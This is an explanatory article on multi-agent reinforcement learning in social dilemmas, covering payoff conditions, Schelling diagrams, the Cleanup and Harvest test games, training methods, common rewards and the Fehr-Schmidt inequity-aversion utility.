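# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas: intrinsic rewards, inequity aversion, self-play and other-play

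## What is a social dilemma when agents have to learn how to cooperate?

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates, yet each participant has a reason not to. Fishing is the usual example. A boat keeps all of any extra catch it takes, while every boat in the area suffers from the thinner stock. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, point out that even a participant who understands the problem cannot solve it alone, because it gives up the extra catch and still suffers from everyone else's overfishing. Standard game theory predicts that people will deplete shared resources like this. Many human communities nevertheless manage their fisheries and irrigation systems well, and social scientists have spent decades trying to work out how.

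Multi-agent reinforcement learning lets researchers study the question in simulation. Several programs share a small artificial world, each learns by trial and error from its own rewards, and the researchers observe whether anything like cooperation appears. The founding papers came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and later groups have mostly reused its test games.

### Agents, policies and returns

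An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation (here a small image of its surroundings), takes an action such as moving left, and receives a number called the reward. Collecting an apple might give a reward of 1, and most steps give 0. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over time.

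Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, one play of the game from start to reset. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At a common setting of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its reward, and an apple 500 steps away for less than 0.01. In a game of 1,000 steps, whether any apples remain at the end therefore barely affects an agent's discounted return at the start.

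### Two players and one choice

The classical models of social dilemmas contain no images, steps or learning. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward for mutual cooperation. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. When only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

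1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: the pair earns more from mutual cooperation than from one player exploiting the other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) interprets the third condition as a preference of the group and the other three as preferences of the individual. Without the third condition, steady cooperation might not be the best two players could do. For example, if R were 3, S were 0 and T were 7, players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 a round, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

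Three games satisfy the conditions in different ways. In the table, a stable outcome is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one defects, one cooperates |
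| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Chicken has greed without fear, because exploiting a cooperator is profitable, but against a defector it is better to give way and earn 1 than to collide and earn 0. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and cooperating earns 4, so two players who were sure of each other would both cooperate. But the partner might defect, which would leave the cooperator with 0.

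Greed and fear are names for differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, states that the terms do not refer to thoughts or feelings, and they have the same meaning when applied to learning algorithms.

### Cooperation as a property of policies

Leibo and colleagues based their definition on the observation that cooperating in a real social dilemma, such as a fishery, takes more than choosing a single action. Real dilemmas extend over time, cooperation comes in degrees, and one party can often see what the other is starting to do before committing itself. Each party also sees only part of the situation. Most importantly, each has to learn how to carry out a cooperative or a selfish plan, and one may be harder to learn than the other.

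The framework that accommodates all this is the partially observable Markov game. For $N$ players it consists of:

- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one step (where every agent stands, which apples are ripe);
- an observation function, which gives player $i$ its own limited view $o^i$ of the state;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function, which turns the current state and everyone's actions into probabilities for the next state;
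- a reward function $r^i$ for each player.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions and not on how the game got there. Each player has a policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$, the probability of action $a^i$ given observation $o^i$. Starting from state $s_0$, player $i$ can expect the discounted return

$$V^i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0 + \gamma\, r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \cdots\right],$$

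where $r^i_t$ is the player's reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways the game may unfold, given the policies of all the players. An agent's return therefore depends on policies it does not control. The one-shot games in the table are the special case with a single state and full observation.

Leibo and colleagues define a two-player sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. Given one policy from each set, R is the expected return when both players use the cooperative policy, P is the expected return when both use the defecting policy, and S and T are the expected returns when one player cooperates and the other defects. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these four numbers satisfy the four conditions above.

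Researchers cannot derive such returns analytically, so they estimate them. They draw policies from the two sets, run them together for an episode, record the rewards in the matching cells of a matrix, and repeat until the averages stabilize. The result is an empirical payoff matrix.

Cooperation is a matter of degree, so Leibo and colleagues classify policies by choosing a measurable behaviour and setting two thresholds on it. In their apple-collecting game Gathering, the behaviour is how often an agent fires a beam that temporarily removes its rival. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation, those above the upper one as defection, and those in between as neither. I don't think this is arbitrary, but the researcher chooses how to sort the policies, so the definition of a social dilemma applies to a game together with a way of sorting policies.

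### More than two players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy as the number of players grows. With five players and two choices each, it has 32 cells. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters. The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). His opening example was ice hockey, where players went without helmets partly because many believed that wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. According to a magazine of the time, only frightening injuries or a compulsory rule would change that.

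A Schelling diagram has the number of *other* players who cooperate on its horizontal axis and two curves above it. Write $c(k)$ for the payoff to a player who cooperates when $k$ others do, and $d(k)$ for the payoff to a player who defects in the same situation. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define an $N$-player sequential social dilemma by three conditions on these curves:

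1. $c(N-1) > d(0)$: universal cooperation pays more than universal defection.
2. $c(N-1) > c(0)$: universal cooperation pays more than cooperating alone.
3. $d(k) > c(k)$ when $k$ is small (fear), or when $k$ is large (greed), or both.

The paper's notation is slightly confusing because its index sometimes counts all cooperators and sometimes only those other than the player. Its two-player examples work only if the index in the fear and greed conditions counts the others, as it does here. With $N = 2$, the payoffs $c(1)$, $c(0)$, $d(1)$ and $d(0)$ are R, S, T and P. The $N$-player definition has no counterpart to the condition 2R > T + S, so it includes games in which players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

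A small public goods game illustrates the diagram. Five players each have one dollar and may put it into a common fund, which is tripled and divided equally among all five. A player who contributes gets back only 60 cents from their own dollar. If $k$ others contribute, a contributor therefore receives $c(k) = 0.6(k+1)$ and a defector receives $d(k) = 1 + 0.6k$. These are parallel lines, with defection always 40 cents higher. Both fear and greed are present, and in the only equilibrium nobody contributes, so everyone ends with 1 dollar instead of the 3 they would have if all contributed.

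The curves need not be parallel, and they can come from learned behaviour. Perolat and colleagues drew a diagram for agents that do or do not use a beam to knock rivals out of an apple-gathering game. Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more no matter how many others used it, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the average return over all players was highest when seven players did not use it.

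Hughes and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma *intertemporal* if defection is the best choice in the short run. More precisely, for any fixed behaviour of the others and every sufficiently short horizon of $k$ steps, the policy with the highest return over the next $k$ steps is a defecting one. The damage from defection comes later. Gathering does not meet this condition, because knocking out a rival takes time at first and brings a benefit only later, when the agent can collect apples without competition.

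### Cleanup and Harvest

Social dilemmas with many participants come in two broad types, a division that *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses. In a public goods dilemma, someone must make a personal sacrifice to provide a resource that everyone will share. In a commons dilemma, the shared resource already exists and each participant is tempted to take too much of it. Hughes and colleagues built one test game of each type for five agents on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

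*Cleanup* is the public goods game. Apples grow in a field, which is supplied with water by a river some distance away. On each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river. Apple growth falls linearly as waste accumulates and stops once the waste reaches a threshold. Each episode begins with waste just above this threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and it takes the agent away from the field, where the others can eat the apples that its cleaning allows to grow.

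In *Harvest*, the commons game, apples regrow on their own, but only near other apples. On each step, an empty site regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two grid steps: 0 if there are none, 0.005 if there is one, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.05 if there are three or more. A site with three apples nearby therefore takes 20 steps on average to regrow its own. If an agent eats one of the three, the average rises to 50 steps, and if another is eaten, it rises to 200. An agent gains as much from eating the last apple as from any other, but the patch then stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000.

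Cooperation in Cleanup requires some agents to do the cleaning, while in Harvest it requires agents to limit how much they harvest.

In both games, agents can also punish each other with a fining beam. The user loses 1 reward and the target loses 50, but only if the beam hits. Each hit therefore removes 51 from the group's total reward, as much as 51 apples would add. In the original version of Harvest, by Perolat and colleagues, the beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps but took no reward from anyone.

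The regrowth probabilities also vary between versions. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of several such games, use much slower rates:

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

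An apple with a single neighbouring apple regrows ten times faster in the 2017 version of Harvest than in the *SocialJax* version, so Harvest scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Checking that a game is a dilemma

Designing a game that looks like a social dilemma is easier than showing that it is one. Hughes and colleagues tested their two games by restricting what some agents could do. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to cooperate. They then trained the agents and plotted the Schelling diagrams, which met the conditions for a social dilemma in both games.

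Later researchers used training to produce both cooperating and defecting policies. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) took its defectors from agents trained only on their own rewards and its cooperators from agents that passed part of their rewards to one another. With seven players in Harvest, defectors earned more reward however many of the others cooperated. Guo and colleagues took cooperators from agents trained on a common reward, and in their open version of Harvest they found fear but no greed, since an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. Harvest therefore resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma in the first study and a Stag Hunt in the second. The studies trained and chose their policies differently and also implemented the game differently, and the results don't separate the effects of these differences.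 In Cleanup, Guo and colleagues found greed, since three cooperators had to clean before apples would grow and any further agent could then gain by staying in the field.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, failed the test. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among all five players, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when the others eat the new growth. Willis and colleagues found that green mushrooms were the better choice even for a purely selfish agent. They also found that total reward was highest with one defector in the group, whereas their definition of a social dilemma requires total reward to rise whenever any agent switches to cooperation. Agents trained there in the ordinary way still ate almost nothing but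 red mushrooms and earned little, because the reward for green ones came too late for the algorithm to connect it with eating them. A poor group outcome can therefore come from a failure to learn, without any conflict of interest.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a social dilemma without sorting policies into two sets. It uses the price of anarchy, which is the best total return the players could achieve divided by the total in their worst Nash equilibrium, and counts a Markov game as a social dilemma when this ratio exceeds 1. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the ratio is 6 divided by 2, or 3. This definition is cleaner in principle, but it requires knowing the equilibria, which are infeasible to compute for a game played from images over 1,000 steps. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) keeps the two sets of policies but gives each player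 its own R, P, S and T, so the definition also covers players with unequal payoffs.

### Measuring how a group does

The return shows how well a single agent is learning, but not how well several agents with conflicting interests are learning, so Perolat et al. and Hughes et al. each report several measures. Let $R^i$ be the undiscounted return of agent $i$ in an episode of $T$ steps.

*Collective return*, also called efficiency, adds up the returns of all agents. Both papers divide the sum by the length of the episode:

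$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right].$$

*Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard economic index of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{D}{2\bar{R}}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average return, and $D$ is the average gap between the returns of two agents over all $N^2$ ordered pairs, including each agent paired with itself. If all agents earn the same, $E$ is 1. If one of five agents earns everything, $E$ is 0.2. The formula requires non-negative returns, and a fine of 50 can easily make a return negative.

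*Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A low value means that the group collected its rewards early and then had none left to collect.

Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. If two agents in a five-agent Cleanup group clean throughout and eat nothing while the other three eat 100 apples each, the group's equality is 0.6. A group that barely cleans, and whose five members eat 5 apples each, gets the maximum equality of 1 with a twelfth of the food. Similarly, a group that eats a single apple near the end of the episode scores very well on sustainability.

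In experiments, the measures do not always improve together. Perolat and colleagues also tracked *peace*, the average number of agents not knocked out by a beam, and found that it fell late in training while efficiency and sustainability rose. The apples had time to regrow because the agents were hitting one another so often that fewer of them were in the orchard at any moment, not because they had learned restraint. When the researchers added walls that made parts of the map easier to defend, inequality rose, because an agent that learned early to keep others out could take most of the apples in its area.

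It helps to count cooperative acts directly, as Hughes and colleagues do with the waste cells that agents clean in Cleanup. But such counts can be misleading. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. They found that agents trained to favour the rewards of others sometimes left apples for them that nobody then picked, so the count rose while the collective return fell.

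## How are the agents trained, and why do selfish learners fail to cooperate?

An agent starts with random network weights and no knowledge of the game. It has no examples of good play to copy, so everything it learns comes from repeating one loop millions of times. In the Gathering experiments of Leibo and colleagues, where two agents compete for apples, the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent receives an image of 16 by 21 pixels, which shows the 15 squares ahead of it and 10 squares to either side.
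2. Its network turns the image into eight numbers, one for each action: a step in any of four directions, a turn to the left or right, firing the beam, and standing still.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except that with probability ε it picks an action at random. Training begins with ε at 1 and lowers it steadily to 0.1.
4. Once both agents have acted, the environment moves on by one step and gives each agent its own reward and its next image.
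5. The agent stores the old image, the action, the reward and the new image as one record. By default it keeps 100,000 records and discards old ones to make room.
6. The learning algorithm draws records at random from this store and adjusts the weights.

The network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

### Two ways of learning from rewards

The eight numbers in this loop are predictions of return. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted return that agent $i$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as it knows how. (The agent sees only its own image, and $s$ is shorthand for that.) The algorithm is Q-learning, and it corrects each prediction like this:

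$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q_i(s,a)\big), \qquad y = r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward the agent received, $s'$ is the situation it reached, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket subtracts the old prediction from $y$, a better-informed prediction that adds the actual reward to the discounted value of the best next action $b$. Suppose the old prediction was 2, the agent ate an apple worth 1, and the best next action has a predicted value of 3. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, $y$ is 3.97, so the bracket is 1.97, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction from 2 to about 2.2. A neural network's predictions depend on its weights rather than on entries in a table, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the square of the bracket over the records it has drawn.

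Hughes and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which the network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates $V(s)$, the return the agent can expect from the present situation. The update moves the actor's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)\, A_t, \qquad A_t = \big(u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k-1}\big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

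The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more probable. The advantage $A_t$ is the difference between how well things went and the critic's estimate. It is the sum of the rewards $u$ from the next $k$ steps and the estimated value of the state the agent reached, minus the original estimate. If the original estimate was 4, an outcome worth 5 makes the action more probable, and an outcome worth 3 makes it less probable. Twenty-four copies of each agent play separate games at the same time and send in updates as they go, instead of drawing on a large store of old records.

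More recent studies mostly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much a single update can change the policy. For Cleanup, Guo and colleagues specify 256 parallel games and 300 million steps.

For a selfish agent, $u$ is simply its own reward from the environment. Neither formula refers to what anyone else earns.

### What the agents share during training

In independent learning, each agent runs its own learning loop and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues assume that one agent's learning affects another's only by slowly changing the other's experience, so neither agent reasons about what the other is learning. They wanted to find out what social effects a given learning rule produces, not to design a better one. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports that, as a practical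 method, independent learning has a poor record of settling on stable policies.

With parameter sharing, one network controls all the agents, each acting on its own observation, and is trained on all their experience. This assumes that the agents are interchangeable, or that the network receives a label telling it which agent it is controlling. The agents can still receive separate rewards, and a shared network can learn to make every agent grab the last apple. Willis and colleagues gave each agent a separate network so that the agents could develop different policies. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues tried both arrangements and found nearly identical learning curves.

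A centralised critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, while each actor still receives only its own observations. The agents need the critic only during training, so they can act separately afterwards. Training the critic requires collecting data from every agent, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. The extra information makes the critic's estimates steadier, but it doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent with a centralised critic still maximises its own return.

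MAPPO is a widely used version of PPO with a centralised critic. Guo and colleagues credit this critic with encouraging prosocial behaviour, and MAPPO did well in Cleanup. However, their Cleanup settings for MAPPO also give all agents a common reward, so the result doesn't show that the critic alone produces cooperation.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues used independent Q-learning to study how the environment affects the behaviour that selfish agents learn. In the game Gathering, an apple gives 1 reward and reappears after a fixed number of steps, so the agents cannot exhaust the supply. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player for a fixed period. Firing earns no reward, and its only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples.

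The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed player stayed away. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less often where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

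To estimate the underlying payoffs, the researchers took peaceful policies from settings with plentiful apples and brief removals, and aggressive policies from settings with scarce apples and long removals, then matched them against each other. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so mutual defection gives a player more reward than being the only cooperator.

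In Wolfpack, two learning agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is higher if both wolves are within the radius, on the reasoning that two wolves can defend a carcass from scavengers better than one. The researchers varied the radius and the team reward relative to the reward for a lone capture, and measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

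Both a higher team reward and a larger radius raised that number. Part of the radius effect must be mechanical, since a larger radius also counts a wolf that just happened to be nearby. But the agents did learn to hunt together, in two ways. In some runs, the wolves met first and then chased the prey together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it. Depending on the setting, the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

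For a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the learners themselves and repeated the measurements in both games:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (later rewards count for more) | more defection | more defection |
| Larger store of experience (1,000,000 records instead of 100,000) | less defection | less defection |
| Larger network | more defection | less defection |

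The larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers explain this by arguing that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so the extra capacity goes into aggression. In Wolfpack, hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone, so it goes into cooperation. A payoff matrix cannot represent this difference because it records what each policy earns, not how hard the policy is to learn. Two games can therefore both have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and still produce opposite results when the learners change.

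In Gathering, an agent with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, has more reason to shoot a rival, because shooting takes time now and brings apples later. If apples reappear faster than one agent can collect them, removing a rival gains nothing, and even these agents stay peaceful. In Harvest the timing is reversed, because eating an apple is rewarded at once and restraint is rewarded later. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners come to cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation. Whether a high discount factor helps cooperation therefore depends on whether cooperation or defection has the delayed reward.

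### Why learning makes the group worse off

Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent in their version of Harvest learned to collect the renewable apples efficiently and sustainably. When several agents learned in the same way, their behavior went through three phases. In the first, which the paper calls "naivety", the agents were so clumsy for roughly 900 episodes that apples stayed plentiful throughout. In the second, the "tragedy", they became skilled at collecting, and at its height they stripped the map by about step 500 of an 1,100-step episode. In the third, the agents fought with the beam, which let the stock recover somewhat.

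Willis and colleagues trained a single agent in Harvest, then added players one at a time, up to seven, and continued training at each step. In all five runs, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven collapsed. These agents came from groups that had been managing the resource well, so they can't have failed merely because they never discovered restraint. The researchers attribute the collapse to incentives, since an agent's share of the loss from slower regrowth shrinks as the group grows, from about half with two players to about a seventh with seven. An agent that takes more gains at first, but when the others follow, they all end up with less.

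The delay before the damage appears makes the problem worse. Discounting shrinks a loss several hundred steps away to almost nothing, and even without discounting, the learning algorithm would have to trace a bare patch back to one of the hundreds of actions the agents had taken. Hughes and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem and consider it one of the two main obstacles to cooperation in such games. The other is that agents have to learn and coordinate their policies as a group, because one agent's restraint achieves little.

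Agents that explore by random actions also tend to find selfish behaviour first. In Harvest, an agent that wanders onto an apple gets an immediate reward, but it gets none for leaving an apple alone. Cooperation is even harder to discover in Cleanup. In the version that Willis and colleagues started from, the river fills with pollution faster than one agent can clean it, and an agent might have to clean for many steps in a row before a single apple grows. They slowed the pollution for smaller groups and began the multi-player training with a policy that could already clean and harvest, trained in a single-player version where any cleaning made some apples grow. Gathering is an exception, because peaceful apple-picking is easier to learn there than aggression.

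Each agent also learns in a non-stationary environment, meaning one that the other agents keep changing. Suppose two agents in Cleanup have learned to clean. The best policy for each of the others is then to stay in the field, and this may look best to the cleaners too, as long as somebody keeps cleaning. If both cleaners leave at the same time, the apples stop growing, and all the agents have learned from conditions that no longer exist. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes greedy behaviour and mutual defection as frequent results of this simultaneous adaptation. Learning from stored experience adds to the difficulty, because some of it reflects how a co-player used to behave.

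Selfish learners can sometimes cooperate in simpler games. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two Q-learners playing a repeated game with two actions reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) confirms that pairs of selfish learners end in mutual defection, as does a whole population with equal learning rates. When learning rates vary, the population instead earns nearly the best possible payoffs by settling on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. The agents in these studies choose between two moves and don't have to learn how to clean a river or hunt. In games that require such skills, studies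 still usually find that selfish learners fail to cooperate, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) starts from that finding.

### Paying every agent the group's total reward

The obvious remedy is to remove the conflict of interest by giving every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards, which researchers call a common reward or team reward. An apple is then worth the same to every agent no matter who eats it, and an agent that cleans the river gains as much as those in the field.

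Hughes and colleagues rejected training agents on a common reward. They wanted to explain how cooperation can arise among individuals with their own interests, and a common reward assumes that those interests already align. They also had practical objections. Agents trained on a group reward may become idle or learn from misleading rewards, and this problem grows with the size of the group. The agents may also depend too heavily on how their particular co-players behave. In realistic settings, an agent may have no access to the others' rewards, for example because they are private.

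Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) raised the worry about idle agents in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, naming it the lazy agent problem. When they used one central learner to control two agents, sometimes only one agent became active. The other's attempts to learn got in its partner's way and lowered the team's reward, so the learner kept it idle. They compare this to a football team trained on the number of goals, where the weaker striker learns not to shoot because its shots usually turn out worse. The problem resembles free-riding, but a free-rider gains by leaving the work to others, while a lazy agent with a common reward would gain by helping if training had found out how it could.

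Separate learners that share a reward face a different problem. When a teammate scores out of an agent's sight, the agent also receives the reward, and the algorithm strengthens whatever the agent happened to be doing. Sunehag and colleagues call these rewards spurious. If seven agents contribute equally, six-sevenths of each agent's reward comes from the actions of the others.

Their solution was to learn how to divide the credit. A value-decomposition network represents the team's expected return as a sum with one term for each agent:

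$$Q\big((h^1,\ldots,h^d),(a^1,\ldots,a^d)\big) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i,a^i)$$

Here $h^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and $a^i$ is its action. Training fits the sum to the team's reward, and each agent then acts on its own term. Sunehag and colleagues tested this method on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs per task, and it performed much better than either separate learners or one central learner. On the hardest version of Fetch, where two agents carry objects through a single narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy until the two shared network weights. In Checkers, sharing weights caused problems because one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

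These were team tasks with no conflict of interest to begin with, so they show that a common reward can be hard to learn from. They don't show whether agents in a social dilemma would do better without one. The *SocialJax* experiments allow that comparison in nine games. Besides Cleanup, the mushroom game and an open Harvest, the games include:

- *Harvest: Closed* and *Harvest: Partnership*, where the apples are in two rooms that agents can defend. Each room has one entrance in the first game and two in the second.
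- *Coins*, for two players, where any coin gives 1 to whoever takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2.
- *Coop Mining*, where an agent can mine iron alone for 1, or two to four agents can mine gold together for 8 each.
- *Gift Refinement*, where a token triples in number when an agent gives it away.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena*, where agents collect tokens for cooperating or defecting and earn the matching payoffs when they meet.

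Guo and colleagues trained independent PPO agents on their own reward, on a common reward, and on mixtures of the two. The table gives the group's mean return ± standard deviation. In the middle column, an agent values a reward to any co-player half as much as the same reward to itself.

| Game | Own reward only | Others' rewards count half | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 162 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
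| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 283 ± 42 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 311 ± 30 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 292 ± 17 | 342 ± 17 |
| Cleanup | 0 ± 0 | 1,780 ± 340 | 970 ± 90 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 741 ± 7 | 726 ± 9 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 415 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 299 ± 25 | 505 ± 18 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 260 ± 23 | 227 ± 17 |

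A common reward produced a higher group return than individual rewards in every game. The return was about 1.6 times as high in Coop Mining and more than 6 times as high in the open version of Harvest, and in Cleanup it rose from no apples to nearly a thousand. Hughes and colleagues had called simple optimization of the group's reward ineffective, citing the lazy agent problem. That now looks too strong as a general claim about these games, at least for groups of up to seven.

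Their concern about credit assignment still has some support. In Cleanup, agents with a common reward earned 45% less than agents that counted others' rewards at half weight. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward helps an agent tell which of its actions led to reward. The result fits that explanation, but the scores at half weight varied widely and the experiment didn't measure credit assignment directly. In Gift Refinement, any move away from a fully common reward sharply lowered the return. Value decomposition beat individual rewards in six of the games but did poorly in the harder ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to the method's simple sum of the agents' values, which can't capture more complicated interactions between them.

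The objection about access still stands despite high scores, because a simulator can give every agent the total reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* partly addresses it. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to the others' observations and actions to estimate how well they are doing without seeing their rewards. The estimate can match the others' actual rewards if all agents have the same reward function; otherwise, it reflects how the agent itself would be rewarded in their situation. The method still requires access to the others' observations and actions, which may be just as private.

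The scores come from agents playing with the group they trained with, so they don't show whether the agents depend on particular co-players either. Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams do, because they cover groups that mix agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their individual rewards. In the open version of Harvest, a single selfish agent severely cut the others' returns. The cooperators had learned to leave apples on the trees so that they would regrow, and the selfish agent ate them all.

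## How does inequity aversion change what agents learn?

A common reward makes every apple worth the same to every agent, but inequity aversion changes rewards less. Each agent keeps its own reward from the environment, its extrinsic reward, and the designer subtracts a penalty when that reward differs from what the other agents are getting. The penalty is an intrinsic reward, a term the designer adds to the extrinsic reward to shape what the agent learns. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) counts one form of inequity aversion among the first methods that got agents to cooperate in Cleanup, a game in which at least one agent has to leave the apple field to clean the river.

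### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

The formula comes from economics. In laboratory experiments, people split money fairly when two of them bargain, but accept very unequal splits when many of them compete. They free-ride on group projects, but mostly stop if the others can punish free-riders. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, argued that a single assumption could explain all of this: some people, but not all, dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of $N$ players with payoffs $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, player $i$ tries to maximize

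$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

The first sum adds up how far other players are ahead of player $i$, and the second adds up how far they are behind. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the aversion to disadvantageous inequity, and $\beta$ sets the aversion to advantageous inequity. Researchers nickname these aversions envy and guilt, but like greed and fear, the names refer to terms in a formula. Dividing by $N-1$ keeps the penalty from growing with group size. The penalty counts inequality between player $i$ and each of the others, but not inequality among the others.

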